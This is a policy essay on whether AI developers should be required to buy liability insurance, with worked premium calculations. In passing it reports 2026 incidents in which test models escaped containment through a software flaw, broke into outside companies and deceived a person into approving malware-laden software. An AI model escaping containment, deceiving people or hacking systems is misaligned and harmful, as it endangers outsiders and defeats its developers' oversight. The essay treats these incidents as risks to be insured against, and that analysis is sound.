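Cyber insurers usually judge a customer from a long questionnaire. It asks, for example, whether the company encrypts its data and whether it requires multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully answer yes to both while encrypting its data badly or exempting some old accounts from multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff write that because the answers are so uninformative, most insurers set prices by revenue and industry.

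Evidence from an earlier study of pricing formulas is more mixed. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined how US insurers priced cyber risk when the market was worth about $2 billion a year. Many policies used a flat rate based on expected loss, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2017) in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Others took account of the customer's revenue or assets and its industry. The more sophisticated ones also used the customer's answers to security questionnaires, so some insurers did try to reward safer customers. But the study looked at documents, so it cannot show whether any company improved its security to get a lower price.

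Insurers then failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Attackers had changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide. Trout expects AI insurers to face fewer opponents who adapt, at least where AI systems are not scheming against their developers. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument for internal testing, because OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. An insurer would have to predict how well containment holds against models that look for ways around it.

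Trout's main defence of crude prices is that they can still limit how much risky work firms do, even if they don't affect how carefully firms do it. A car insurer that charges by the mile discourages driving without knowing anything about the driver. Trout notes that cyber insurance has been profitable with prices based on measures such as company size and sector. He argues that premiums which rise with a developer's scale would help slow the race between developers.

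Whether a premium would restrain work before a model's release depends on what the insurer bases it on. A premium based on revenue or customer numbers would not rise when a developer trained a new model or ran ten times as many tests. Computing power, one of the measures Weil proposes, would track internal work better. Suppose the insurer charged $5 million for each training run above a certain size. A developer would drop a run that it expected to earn only $3 million, but it would pay the same $5 million for a well-contained run as for a reckless one. Charging for each test could do harm, because many tests are meant to find dangers and a developer could save money by running fewer.

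### Why insurers avoid close inspection

An insurer could learn more by sending in its own engineers. But Schwarcz and Wolff say many cyber insurers stick to questionnaires because brokers and customers dislike intrusive checks and can take their business to a competitor that asks for less. Insurers may also prefer questionnaires because they are cheap.

Even an insurer that did gain access to a developer would have trouble recovering what it spent on safety. Suppose it pays $300,000 to redesign the developer's test environment, which cuts expected claims by $200,000 a year. The insurer recovers its money during the second year if the developer stays. But policies usually last one year, and the yearly renewal that the optimists of 2012 counted as a strength also gives customers a chance to leave. A rival can then offer the safer developer a lower price because it has no redesign to pay off.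 An insurer that expects this will not pay for the redesign.

A mandate would remove only some of this pressure. A developer could no longer avoid inspection by going without insurance, but it could still pick the insurer that inspected least. The problem would largely disappear if one insurer covered the whole industry, as Trout proposes.

### Safeguards as a condition of cover

Trout also argues that insurers can require a safeguard even if they can't put a price on it, by refusing to cover companies that lack it or refusing to pay their claims. He says cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* similarly credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Companies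 had other reasons to adopt it, so it is unclear how much insurers contributed.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes impose such conditions but doubt that insurers know which ones matter most. To show how insecure AI systems are, they cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those companies, 97% had no access controls for their AI systems. This figure could equally support Trout, since an insurer could demand access controls. It would be stronger evidence if we also knew what proportion of unbreached companies lacked them.

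Some AI insurance already comes with conditions. CSIS reports that AIUC, Trout's employer, covers only customers that meet its standard for AI agents and undergo outside evaluations every quarter, so some customers will accept regular checks in return for cover. But agents in commercial use are easier to evaluate than an unfinished model.

The incidents of July 2026 illustrate how much the value of an insurer's conditions on internal testing would depend on how the insurer checked them. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding. If an insurer had required isolation and accepted a questionnaire as proof, the company might have confirmed in good faith that its tests were isolated. An engineer who tried to reach an outside website from a test machine would probably have found the fault.

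That check would not have revealed the flaw that let OpenAI's models out. A more useful condition in that case would have required someone with authority to halt a test to review any forbidden internet access, such as the access an OpenAI team noticed in late May. But an insurer can more easily verify that a written procedure exists than that staff would follow it under pressure to finish a model.

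Trout says that cyber insurers have begun to supplement questionnaires by scanning customers' systems continuously and working with cloud providers, but CSIS writes that they never acquired tools to inspect their customers' security from the inside. The two may be describing different depths of inspection. An outside scan finds weaknesses that an intruder could reach, but it would not ordinarily reveal that a test machine can connect outwards, or what a model is doing in a closed test.

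### Lawyers and missing records

Insurers can choose better conditions if they know which safeguards failed in past incidents, but lawyers often keep that information from them. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry. They found that a company under attack typically calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually runs. A lawyer often then hires the technical investigators on the company's behalf. US law can shield material that investigators prepare for a lawyer from people suing the company, who could otherwise use a report that it had failed to update its software to help prove negligence.

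*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which drew on more than sixty interviews, found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers written findings. The two studies share three authors and probably many of the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

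Interviews can show that a practice exists but not exactly how common it is. Industry data suggest that lawyers are at least widely involved. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020.

Insurers accept this partly because lawsuits are expensive. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Keeping damaging evidence from claimants can save the insurer money on the present claim, while lessons from a written report might mainly prevent later claims. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise demand symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

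Trout concedes that insurers sometimes find spending on lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety measures, and he thinks only public policy can fix this. He favours disclosure duties and, for catastrophes, strict liability, under which a developer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest making incident investigations confidential even when no lawyer leads them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence.

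AI testing could make the problem worse because the developer may hold the only record of what happened, as Anthropic did when its victims noticed nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the state says the company admitted, so developers' lawyers may become more cautious about what staff write down. Reporting laws would limit how much developers can withhold. CSIS notes that Illinois adopted one in July 2026 that gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

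Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests early instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, a decade after the Washington meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff's proposal doesn't rule out compulsory insurance, and Trout also wants more disclosure.

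### What insurers can see inside an AI developer

CSIS considers missing information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It relies on an October 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS writes that generative AI fails three of them outright. It gives two different lists of the three, but both include the insurer's lack of information about the customer.

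A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market supports this diagnosis. It found that most answers were based on opinion because underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI. CSIS's preferred remedy is to license independent verification organisations, an idea developed by the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored the research. The survey offers no evidence for this remedy.

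CSIS also reports an objection from Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims. This is compatible with Abraham's doubts about insurers as regulators, since insurers can pay claims reliably without preventing many accidents.

The Lloyd's survey concerned businesses that use AI. CSIS observes that specialist AI cover is easier to write when the customer controls the model, as a frontier developer does, because the underwriter can check how the customer trained and managed it. There are also very few frontier developers. A cyber insurer can't spend $50,000 inspecting a shop that pays a $5,000 premium, but a $2 million inspection would add only 5% to a $40 million premium. Insurers may therefore examine frontier developers more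 closely than the cyber record suggests.

Getting access to the model is harder. Trout argues that insurers can generate data by stress-testing AI systems, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. They could test a public model without the developer's help, but they would need the developer's permission to test a prototype. Some finished models are restricted too. Anthropic, for example, has offered its Mythos model only to vetted users. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted releases and public benchmarks that models have outgrown leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

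Testing an unreleased model can also cause the kind of accident an insurer wants to prevent. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that concealed malware. The same month, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. An insurer that ran its own tests could become responsible for such damage. The alternative is to rely on results from the developer, which has a reason to make its model look safe.

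The insurer could instead place its own engineers alongside the developer's test team. OpenAI let METR's investigators in, but not to assess its safeguards, which an underwriter would most need to examine. If a developer could not legally train a model without insurance, it would have less power to impose such limits, unless another insurer would accept those limits.

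## The case that a mandate would favour established firms, and the case that it would not

If the law forbade developers to train frontier models without insurance, an insurer could keep a company out of the industry by refusing to cover it or by charging more than it could pay. This is much less of a risk for an established firm, which has the revenue to pay a high premium and, if the rules allow, the assets to insure itself. A mandate meant to make developers careful might therefore leave the current leaders with fewer competitors.

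The arguments on both sides rest mainly on reasoning about costs, with some interviews and market observation behind them.

### One policy, two budgets

Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to carry insurance with a $500 million limit, and insurers charge an annual premium of 8% of that limit (the "rate on line"). That rate is plausible, since Trout talked to insurers and expected rates of roughly 6% to 10% for limits of a few hundred million dollars. Each developer then pays $40 million a year, which is 0.2% of the budget of an established firm that spends $20 billion a year and 20% of the budget of an entrant that spends $200 million.

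The gap comes entirely from the flat limit. If the law instead set the limit at 5% of a developer's budget, the entrant would need $10 million of cover and the established firm $1 billion. Both would pay 0.4% of their budgets.

Insurers might also charge the entrant a higher rate because they have a shorter record to judge it by. The table shows what happens if the entrant pays 16% while the established firm still pays 8%.

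| Required limit | Entrant's rate | Entrant's premium | Share of entrant's budget | Established firm's premium | Share of established firm's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million for everyone | 8% | $40 million | 20% | $40 million | 0.2% |
| $500 million for everyone | 16% | $80 million | 40% | $40 million | 0.2% |
| 5% of budget | 8% | $0.8 million | 0.4% | $80 million | 0.4% |
| 5% of budget | 16% | $1.6 million | 0.8% | $80 million | 0.4% |

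With a proportional limit, a doubled rate costs the entrant an extra 0.4% of its budget. With a flat limit, it costs another 20%.

However, proportional limits give victims less protection. The damage from a containment failure depends on what the model can do and which systems it reaches, so a small developer's model could do as much harm as a large one's. If the entrant had $200 million of its own and $10 million of cover, victims of a $700 million accident would be left $490 million short, whereas under the flat limit they would be paid in full.

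Even with proportional limits, developers would still have to pay for a risk assessment. Before quoting a price, an insurer that wanted to know the risk would have specialists examine how the developer trains, tests and contains its models. If that cost $2 million for any developer, it would take 1% of the entrant's budget and 0.01% of the established firm's. Adding the $800,000 price of the entrant's policy under the proportional limit would bring its total to 1.4% of its budget, against 0.41% for the established firm.

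An entrant with one model and one test environment would take less time to inspect than a firm with dozens, but the inspection is unlikely to cost a hundred times less. An insurer might save money by sending small developers a questionnaire instead, as cyber insurers do, but it would then learn little about whether they were safe.

### Finding an insurer, or doing without one

If insurers have less cover to sell than the law requires developers to buy, they can choose whom to serve, and personal connections may influence the choice. Two would-be founders, Flo and Rudolf, spent a month considering starting an AI insurance company, during which they talked to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They decided against it, partly because they lacked contacts in what they describe as a very network-based field. They also found that insurers value a claims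 history above any other evidence, and that anyone without one "will have a hard time".

They were trying to sell insurance, so their experience does not show that insurers would turn away a new AI developer, though it makes that worry more credible. A new developer could hire a broker with the contacts it lacks, but a broker working on commission has more reason to spend time on an $80 million premium than on an $800,000 one.

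An insurer could hold established firms' public records against them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed testing accidents in 2026. But Anthropic could also show that it had reviewed its past test runs and found very few break-ins. An entrant with no known accidents may have run few tests, or never checked them for accidents.

An established firm may not need an outside insurer. Many large companies buy insurance from a captive, an insurance company they own. Trout warns that if firms could satisfy the mandate with captives that cover only their parent company, the largest AI firms would insure themselves and leave the rest of the industry "out in the cold".

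A mandate could favour established firms through shared costs. Suppose a specialist insurer spends $50 million a year on engineers and risk models and divides the bill equally among five developers, so that each pays $10 million. If the three largest leave to insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), the other two must each pay $25 million, even though they have become no more dangerous. Trout would bar captives for this reason, and because he expects a captive to do little to restrain its parent.

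### Who makes the objection

Complaints that AI rules favour large companies often concern regulation in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that regulating AI development would make it harder for start-ups to compete. In *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, it says that audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take money and staff time, which start-ups lack and their larger rivals often have plenty of. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

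Its guide objects to regulating development and often prefers to apply existing liability law to harmful uses of AI. An insurer's assessment before a training run would resemble the audits the guide criticises, so its point about fixed costs also applies to underwriting. That point applies less to the premium, which is partly a price for the kind of legal liability the firm would rather rely on. A focus on harmful use is also poorly suited to testing accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, in which the developer was running its own models and no customer had misused anything.

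Kai Zenner, chief of staff to a member of the European Parliament, has warned that small European companies could lose out if insurers take the lead on AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press. Most of these companies use AI models built by others, and they might back away from AI if cover became too expensive or unavailable. This is an argument against a broad mandate that also covers businesses using AI. A mandate limited to a handful of frontier developers would affect these companies mainly through the prices those developers charge.

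Two scholars who see insurance as useful have stated the objection to compulsory AI cover more directly. Trout is concerned that captives would weaken competition. Anat Lior raises the objection in *Insuring AI* (2022) in order to answer it. She writes that one could claim that a strict duty to insure "would stifle innovation" because the cost of premiums would deter manufacturers from entering the market, though she does not attribute this view to anyone.

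The same reasoning can also apply to developers that publish their models' weights. They cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it, and they can see little of how people use it, so an insurer would probably charge them more. The extra charge would be fair to the extent that publication adds to the risk. But a plan to release the weights later does not make it more dangerous to test the model before publication. Under Weil's plan, a single policy would cover all of a developer's operations, so the developer might have trouble telling whether its insurer had charged for publication or for something else.

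### How insurance could help small firms compete

Lior's reply grew out of an earlier dispute over whether strict liability would let rich companies monopolise AI because small ones could not pay for the damage their systems caused. In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, Lior (2021) argued that the AI industry was already becoming concentrated for reasons not substantially connected with strict liability, and that insurance could help small companies enter and compete despite that liability. In 2022 Lior used the second argument against the objection to compulsory insurance, writing that cover would let companies "big and small" hedge their risks and compete.

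Trout says the argument rests on the trouble small companies have spreading risk by themselves. If the entrant with a $200 million budget has a 1% chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, its expected cost is only $1 million a year. But to be sure of surviving that claim without insurance, it would have to keep $100 million in the bank. If it could earn an extra 15% a year by putting that money into its business, keeping the money idle would cost $15 million a year. A $100 million policy at a rate of 8% would cost $8 million, so the entrant would be better off buying it.

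The established firm could pay the same claim out of 0.5% of its annual budget, so spending $8 million to avoid an expected cost of $1 million would be a bad bargain. Flo and Rudolf similarly concluded that frontier developers make poor customers for insurers, because they are so large that they mostly don't need outside insurance, and because they understand the risk much better than an insurer does.

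An insurer can carry the entrant's risk more cheaply than the entrant can because it holds many policies. Flo and Rudolf give the example of an insurer that charges £100 for a policy with a 10% chance of a £600 claim. If it sells ten policies, two claims cost it more than it collected, and the chance of at least two is about 26%. If it sells a hundred, the chance of at least the same proportion of claims, twenty, is about 0.2%. An insurer with more policies therefore needs less money in reserve for each one.

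This calculation assumes that the claims are independent. There are fewer than a hundred frontier developers, and several of them might use the same contractor or the same software to contain their tests, so one flaw could cause several accidents. An insurer could pool the developers' risks with unrelated ones such as storms and factory fires, but would gain little from pooling them with one another.

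Some evidence suggests that small AI companies use insurance to keep up with large ones. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe had made similar promises. According to Trout and colleagues, smaller AI vendors bought insurance so that they could make comparable promises. The writers have a commercial interest, but their account is plausible because customers have more reason to trust a small vendor's promise to pay if an insurer backs it.

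Flo and Rudolf also met several legal AI companies that wanted AI-specific insurance. Some complained that they could not find it ready-made, and one had arranged its own policy with an insurer specialising in property law. At least one wanted cover mostly because a contract required it.

These companies all sell products, and being insured helps them win customers. Insurance for testing accidents would bring in few extra sales, because the likely victims are outsiders who do not choose the developer. It would benefit an entrant's business mainly by helping the entrant survive an accident. That matters most to an entrant whose investors care about the long term, and much less to one that expects to succeed or fail within two years.

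Lior's argument also supports making insurance available more than it supports making it compulsory, because a small company that gains from cover will buy it without being told to. In 2022, Lior did not support a comprehensive compulsory scheme. She expected most businesses with a large effect on the public to buy liability insurance eventually because they would anticipate lawsuits.

Her argument supports a mandate only if compulsion would also make cover cheaper or easier to find. Trout argued in 2024 that it would, because ending adverse selection and spreading risk more widely would keep premiums down and so keep barriers to entry low. This could happen if the promise of steady demand attracted more insurers. If it did not, premiums could rise instead, because insurers can charge more when customers are required to buy cover.

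Lior's work is also difficult to apply to frontier developers because she was thinking mostly of AI that takes over existing activities, such as driving cars or guarding buildings. Insurers already have many customers in those fields and long records of what goes wrong, but they have nothing similar for testing unreleased models.

She expects early adopters of a new technology to pay high premiums, which then fall as insurers learn. This pattern may help entrants more than she suggests. The early buyers of frontier AI insurance would mostly be today's established firms. Their premiums would fund the insurers' learning, and a developer that reached the frontier five years later might pay less as a result. How much less would depend on whether lessons from OpenAI's tests applied to a newcomer that worked differently.

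Her claim that AI was becoming concentrated anyway also appears in Trout's work. Trout accepted in 2024 that liability would create new barriers to entry but noted that scholars, including Lior, expected the industry to produce natural monopolies regardless. (A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, usually because starting up costs so much.) The argument has some merit, because a developer that already spends $1 billion a year would pay only 4% of its budget for the $40 million policy, and the cost of computing would be a far greater obstacle.

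But the argument depends on the assumption that reaching the frontier will stay expensive. An entrant trying to get there with cheaper methods, on $200 million a year, would have the best chance of proving that assumption wrong, and a $40 million premium would hurt it most.

### Exempting small developers, or charging by size

The simplest way to protect the $200 million entrant is to leave it out of the mandate. Trout would require only a few developers at the very frontier to carry insurance. He expects their premiums to be high, but the major developers to be able to afford them. A law might borrow a threshold from Anthropic's draft federal bill, such as $1 billion a year in research spending, and the entrant would be well below it.

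An exemption for the smallest developers is hard to reconcile with the main argument for a mandate, because they are the least able to pay for the harm they might do. Exempting them makes sense only if they cannot cause very large accidents or if there are other good reasons to insure the big firms. Trout offers other reasons, mainly the race for market share and the underfunding of safety research. Assuming that small developers cannot cause very large accidents is reasonable as long as only very expensive training produces dangerous capabilities. That assumption would be wrong if an exempt developer found a cheap way to produce them.

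A threshold also creates a sudden cost for a growing company. Trout suggests limits of about $2 billion or more, though he doubts that the market would supply them without government pressure. At the 8% rate, a $2 billion limit would cost $160 million a year. A developer that raised its research spending from $950 million to $1.05 billion would go from paying nothing to paying about 15% of its research budget, just as it was catching up with the leaders. It might well decide to stay below the threshold.

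The law could avoid this by phasing in the requirement as research spending rises. If the required limit were half of any research spending above $1 billion, the same developer would need $25 million of cover and pay $2 million for it. It would need the full $2 billion only when it spent $5 billion a year on research.

Another approach would make every frontier developer contribute, with the largest paying most. Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed "shared residual liability", which would make frontier firms jointly responsible for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. He explained on the legal website Lawfare that the proposal is modelled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. An account on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests estimating each firm's riskiness from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue.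 The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses broadly similar formulas to set each bank's payments.

Suppose an entrant with $200 million caused $1.2 billion of damage. If the formula assigned 60% of the $1 billion it could not pay to one established firm and 40% to another, those firms would pay $600 million and $400 million. This would suit the entrant very well financially, because its larger rivals would guarantee its debts and it would pay no premium.

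Firms that share each other's losses have a reason to monitor one another, so a newcomer's rivals would want to monitor it. Friedman counts this as an advantage, but it could hurt competition. Established firms could insist on safety standards that happened to suit their own methods, or demand technical details that the newcomer would rather keep secret.

The result also depends heavily on how size is measured. At the earlier example's charge of $5 million per large training run, an entrant that did two runs would pay $10 million, or 5% of its $200 million budget, while an established firm that did twenty would pay $100 million, or 0.5% of its $20 billion budget. The charge would be a heavier burden on the entrant, even though the established firm would pay ten times as much, because an entrant has to do large training runs before it has a large business.

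A charge based on revenue would spare an entrant with nothing yet to sell, though at the price of ignoring its internal tests.

### Separating a barrier from a lost subsidy

An entrant arguably should already have been paying part of what a mandate would cost it. Potential victims in effect subsidise a developer that could not pay a court judgment, because they would bear the unpaid losses. An established firm that can pay its own debts gets no such subsidy, so a premium that ends it puts the two on more equal terms. A fixed fee or a lack of contacts, by contrast, is an ordinary barrier to entry, because it is unrelated to the harm an entrant might cause.

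The $40 million premium contains some of each. Suppose the entrant and the established firm both have a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $700 million of harm. The law requires each to buy $500 million of cover for losses above the first $200 million, which is the most the entrant could pay.

Without insurance, the entrant has an expected liability of $2 million a year and leaves another $5 million of expected harm with its victims. The established firm can pay in full, so its expected liability is $7 million. With insurance, each firm pays the $40 million premium and expects to pay another $2 million towards accidents, for a total of $42 million. The mandate therefore raises the entrant's costs by $40 million and the established firm's by $35 million, and the $5 million difference is the subsidy that the entrant loses.

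Both firms pay the other $35 million, which covers the insurer's expenses, capital and ambiguity loading. That is 17.5% of the entrant's budget and less than 0.2% of the established firm's. Some of this money benefits victims, because it helps the insurer pay their claims, but it is still a heavy fixed cost for a small company. The argument that a mandate merely ends a subsidy covers only one-eighth of what the entrant pays.

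If the established firm could use a captive, the entrant would be at an even greater disadvantage. The established firm could avoid much of the $35 million by keeping the risk within its own group, so its costs would hardly change, while the entrant would still pay $40 million to an outside insurer.

A higher rate for the entrant can also be either kind of cost. If insurers charged the entrant 16% only because they knew less about it, the additional $40 million would be a barrier. If its chance of an accident were 2%, twice the established firm's, $5 million of the increase would reflect harm that its victims would otherwise bear. A regulator could not tell from the price alone which explanation was right.

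Ending the subsidy could still reduce competition, which might hurt the public. A new developer can bring lower prices and a different approach to safety. If a government wanted to encourage entrants, it could openly pay part of their premiums, perhaps only if they passed an assessment. That would at least spread the cost among taxpayers instead of leaving it with the people harmed.

Capping liability is a less targeted way of keeping premiums affordable. Trout argued in 2024 that a cap was justified partly by the benefits that frontier AI might bring to others. He would set it well above what the liable firms could pay, and he doubts that raising it far beyond, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful. A much lower cap would mainly help established firms. Under a $700 million cap, an established firm that did $10 billion of damage would escape $9.3 billion of liability. The entrant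 would gain almost nothing, because it could never have paid more than its own $200 million plus whatever its policy covered.

The share of the premium that is a lost subsidy depends mainly on the chance of an accident. At 1% a year, the subsidy accounts for $5 million of the entrant's $40 million premium. At 5%, it would account for $25 million, and most of the premium would be for harm that the entrant had been leaving to other people. An insurer that did not know which figure was closer to the truth might charge $40 million in either case.

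## Whether a hazard with no loss history can be priced

The chance of an accident determines whether an entrant's premium is mostly a barrier or mostly a lost subsidy. Insurers usually estimate this chance from past claims, but frontier developers have produced almost none. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, the testing incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 caused no reported damage, and the shortage of claims makes such risks hard to price.

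Insurers cover some events that have rarely or never happened. They need methods to price these risks without relying on past claims, and they add an ambiguity loading, which is an extra charge for uncertainty about the risk. This charge is likely to be largest for the newest developers.

### Methods that do not need claims

The simplest way to price a policy is experience rating, which uses the customer's own past losses. When a customer has too few losses, an insurer can use exposure rating, which starts from the scale and type of the customer's activity. Insurers can base workers' compensation prices on payroll because thousands of other employers have reported their injuries. Nobody knows the average damage per thousand test runs of an unreleased model, so exposure rating alone cannot yet price testing accidents.

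Insurers can also price a hazard by simulating accidents. A hurricane model generates tens of thousands of artificial years, calculates the insured damage in each and averages the results. Verisk, which sells such models, estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide average $171 billion a year. Most simulated years fall below the average, and a few far exceed it. The simulated losses can be larger than any on record because the model is based on how storms behave and how buildings fail.

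For AI testing, the equivalent would be a causal model that follows an accident step by step. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests a year with a model's safeguards switched off. The insurer guesses that one test in 100 lets the model reach the internet, that staff overlook one escape in 20, and that one overlooked escape in ten does $500 million of damage. That makes two escapes a year and a major accident about once a century, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. But if each of the three true rates is double the guess, the chance of a major accident is about 8% a year and the expected loss is $40 million.

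An insurer could check the first step by making its own attempt to get out of the test network. For the last step it would have to rely on expert elicitation, which means asking several specialists for their estimates and combining them. The result depends on the method of combining. If three specialists put the annual chance of a major accident at 1%, 3% and 8%, the ordinary average is 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answer, is 2.9%. On a $500 million limit, the expected loss is $20 million using the ordinary average and about $14 million using the geometric mean.

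Trout notes that causal modelling usually costs more than counting claims, so insurers tend to do it only for catastrophes, and that thin data make the results speculative. His one encouraging example is nuclear insurance. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

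### Thirty years without a major loss

A clean record is also evidence. If six developers have each spent five years at the frontier without a major loss, the insurer has thirty developer-years of evidence. It cannot conclude that the probability of a major loss is zero, so it has to combine the record with a "prior", an assumption about the probability made before looking at the record.

A uniform prior treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. The estimate after thirty clean years is then:

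(losses + 1) ÷ (years + 2) = 1 ÷ 32 = 3.1% a year

The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more of the initial weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a lower estimate:

(losses + 0.5) ÷ (years + 1) = 0.5 ÷ 31 = 1.6% a year

A cautious insurer might instead ask how high the annual probability of a loss could be without making the clean record very surprising. If it were 9.5%, thirty clean years would happen about 5% of the time (0.905 multiplied by itself thirty times), so statisticians call 9.5% the 95% upper bound.

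| Method | Annual probability | Expected loss on a $500 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 1.6% | $8 million |
| Uniform prior | 3.1% | $16 million |
| 95% upper bound | 9.5% | $47.5 million |

These figures assume that every major loss uses up the whole limit. The highest is about six times the lowest, although all three come from the same record. The $40 million premium used in earlier examples falls inside the range, so a regulator could not use this record to show that the premium was too high or too low.

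If one of the six developers had a major loss in the next developer-year, the uniform-prior estimate would almost double to 6.1%, and the Jeffreys estimate would almost triple to 4.7%. An insurer that relied on the loss record would then raise the premium for all six, including the most careful.

Waiting for more data is impractical for very rare accidents. To lower the upper bound on each developer's accident rate to 0.1% a year, the industry would need about 3,000 developer-years without an accident, which would take ten developers 300 years.

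The record may also omit losses that nobody has discovered yet. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. Harm from AI testing can go unnoticed too, as it did for three months at the companies Anthropic's models had broken into.

### The cost of having a short record

If the insurer looks only at an entrant's own record of two clean years, the uniform-prior estimate of an accident is 1 ÷ 4, or 25% a year. The expected loss on a $500 million limit is then $125 million, more than half the $200 million budget of the entrant in the earlier examples. Almost all of the 25% comes from the prior. An established firm with five clean years would get 14% by the same method.

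Pooling the industry's record removes this penalty. Adding the entrant's two clean years to the other thirty gives every developer an estimate of 1 ÷ 34, or 2.9%, and an expected loss of about $15 million. Car insurers similarly price new drivers from the records of other new drivers.

New drivers still pay more because insurers have seen enough of them to know that they crash more often. Nobody has comparable evidence about new AI developers. An insurer could suspect that they are more dangerous because their staff have run fewer tests, or less dangerous because their models are weaker. Pooling protects an entrant from being charged more for having a short record, but an insurer could still charge it more on a guess that it is more dangerous.

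Pooling also requires access to the data. If one insurer covers the established firms and keeps their incident reports to itself, a rival quoting for the entrant has only the two years of data to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and that reinsurers encourage a standard way of classifying them. It cites as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice data to develop safer practices. Trout's many co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though none of them necessarily endorses every claim.

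The same report predicts that any advantage from private claims data will fade quickly because the technology changes fast. This would help entrants, but only because established firms' records would lose their value too. Entrants might also benefit because, as Trout observes, insurers in a new market sometimes charge too little, partly to gather loss data before their rivals do. An underpriced policy might become much more expensive after the first large claim.

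### How much underwriters add for ambiguity

The range in the table leaves the insurer with an ambiguous probability, and researchers have asked insurers what they charge in that situation. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) starts from businesses' difficulty in buying cover for hazards such as leaking underground storage tanks. It reports surveys of underwriters, actuaries (who calculate the expected cost of claims) and reinsurers, all of whom help to set prices.

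The underwriters' questionnaire went to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and 43 of them returned 171 copies. It described a 1% chance of a $1 million loss and asked for a premium that excluded expenses and profit. The expected loss was therefore always $10,000. In some cases the experts agreed on the 1%, while in others it was only a best estimate and they disagreed widely. Similarly, the loss was either exactly $1 million or somewhere between nothing and $2 million. Each underwriter priced all four combinations for an unnamed risk, and again for either an earthquake at a factory or a leaking tank of toxic chemicals. Their average answers imply these premiums:

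| Risk | Probability and loss both known | Probability ambiguous | Loss uncertain | Both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Storage tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability alone raised the premium for the tank by 54%. When the size of the loss was also uncertain, the premium was more than three times the expected loss. If AI insurers charged a similar multiple, the $16 million expected loss from the uniform prior would become a premium of about $50 million before expenses.

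That multiplier is only a rough guide. 32 underwriters priced the tank, fewer than one in five questionnaires came back, and nobody had money at stake or faced a competitor. An underwriter who quoted three times the expected loss in a real market might lose the customer.

The actuaries' answers are more worrying for AI. Of the 1,165 who received a questionnaire, 463 sent valid replies. In one scenario, they priced a warranty on 100,000 computer components, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected cost was $1 per component. When components failed independently, the median price rose from $1.05 with a known probability to $2 with an ambiguous one. When all the components would fail together or not at all, it rose from $1.22 to about $11. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, but the gap is large. A flaw in software that several AI developers use to contain their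 tests would also combine an ambiguous probability with losses that occur together.

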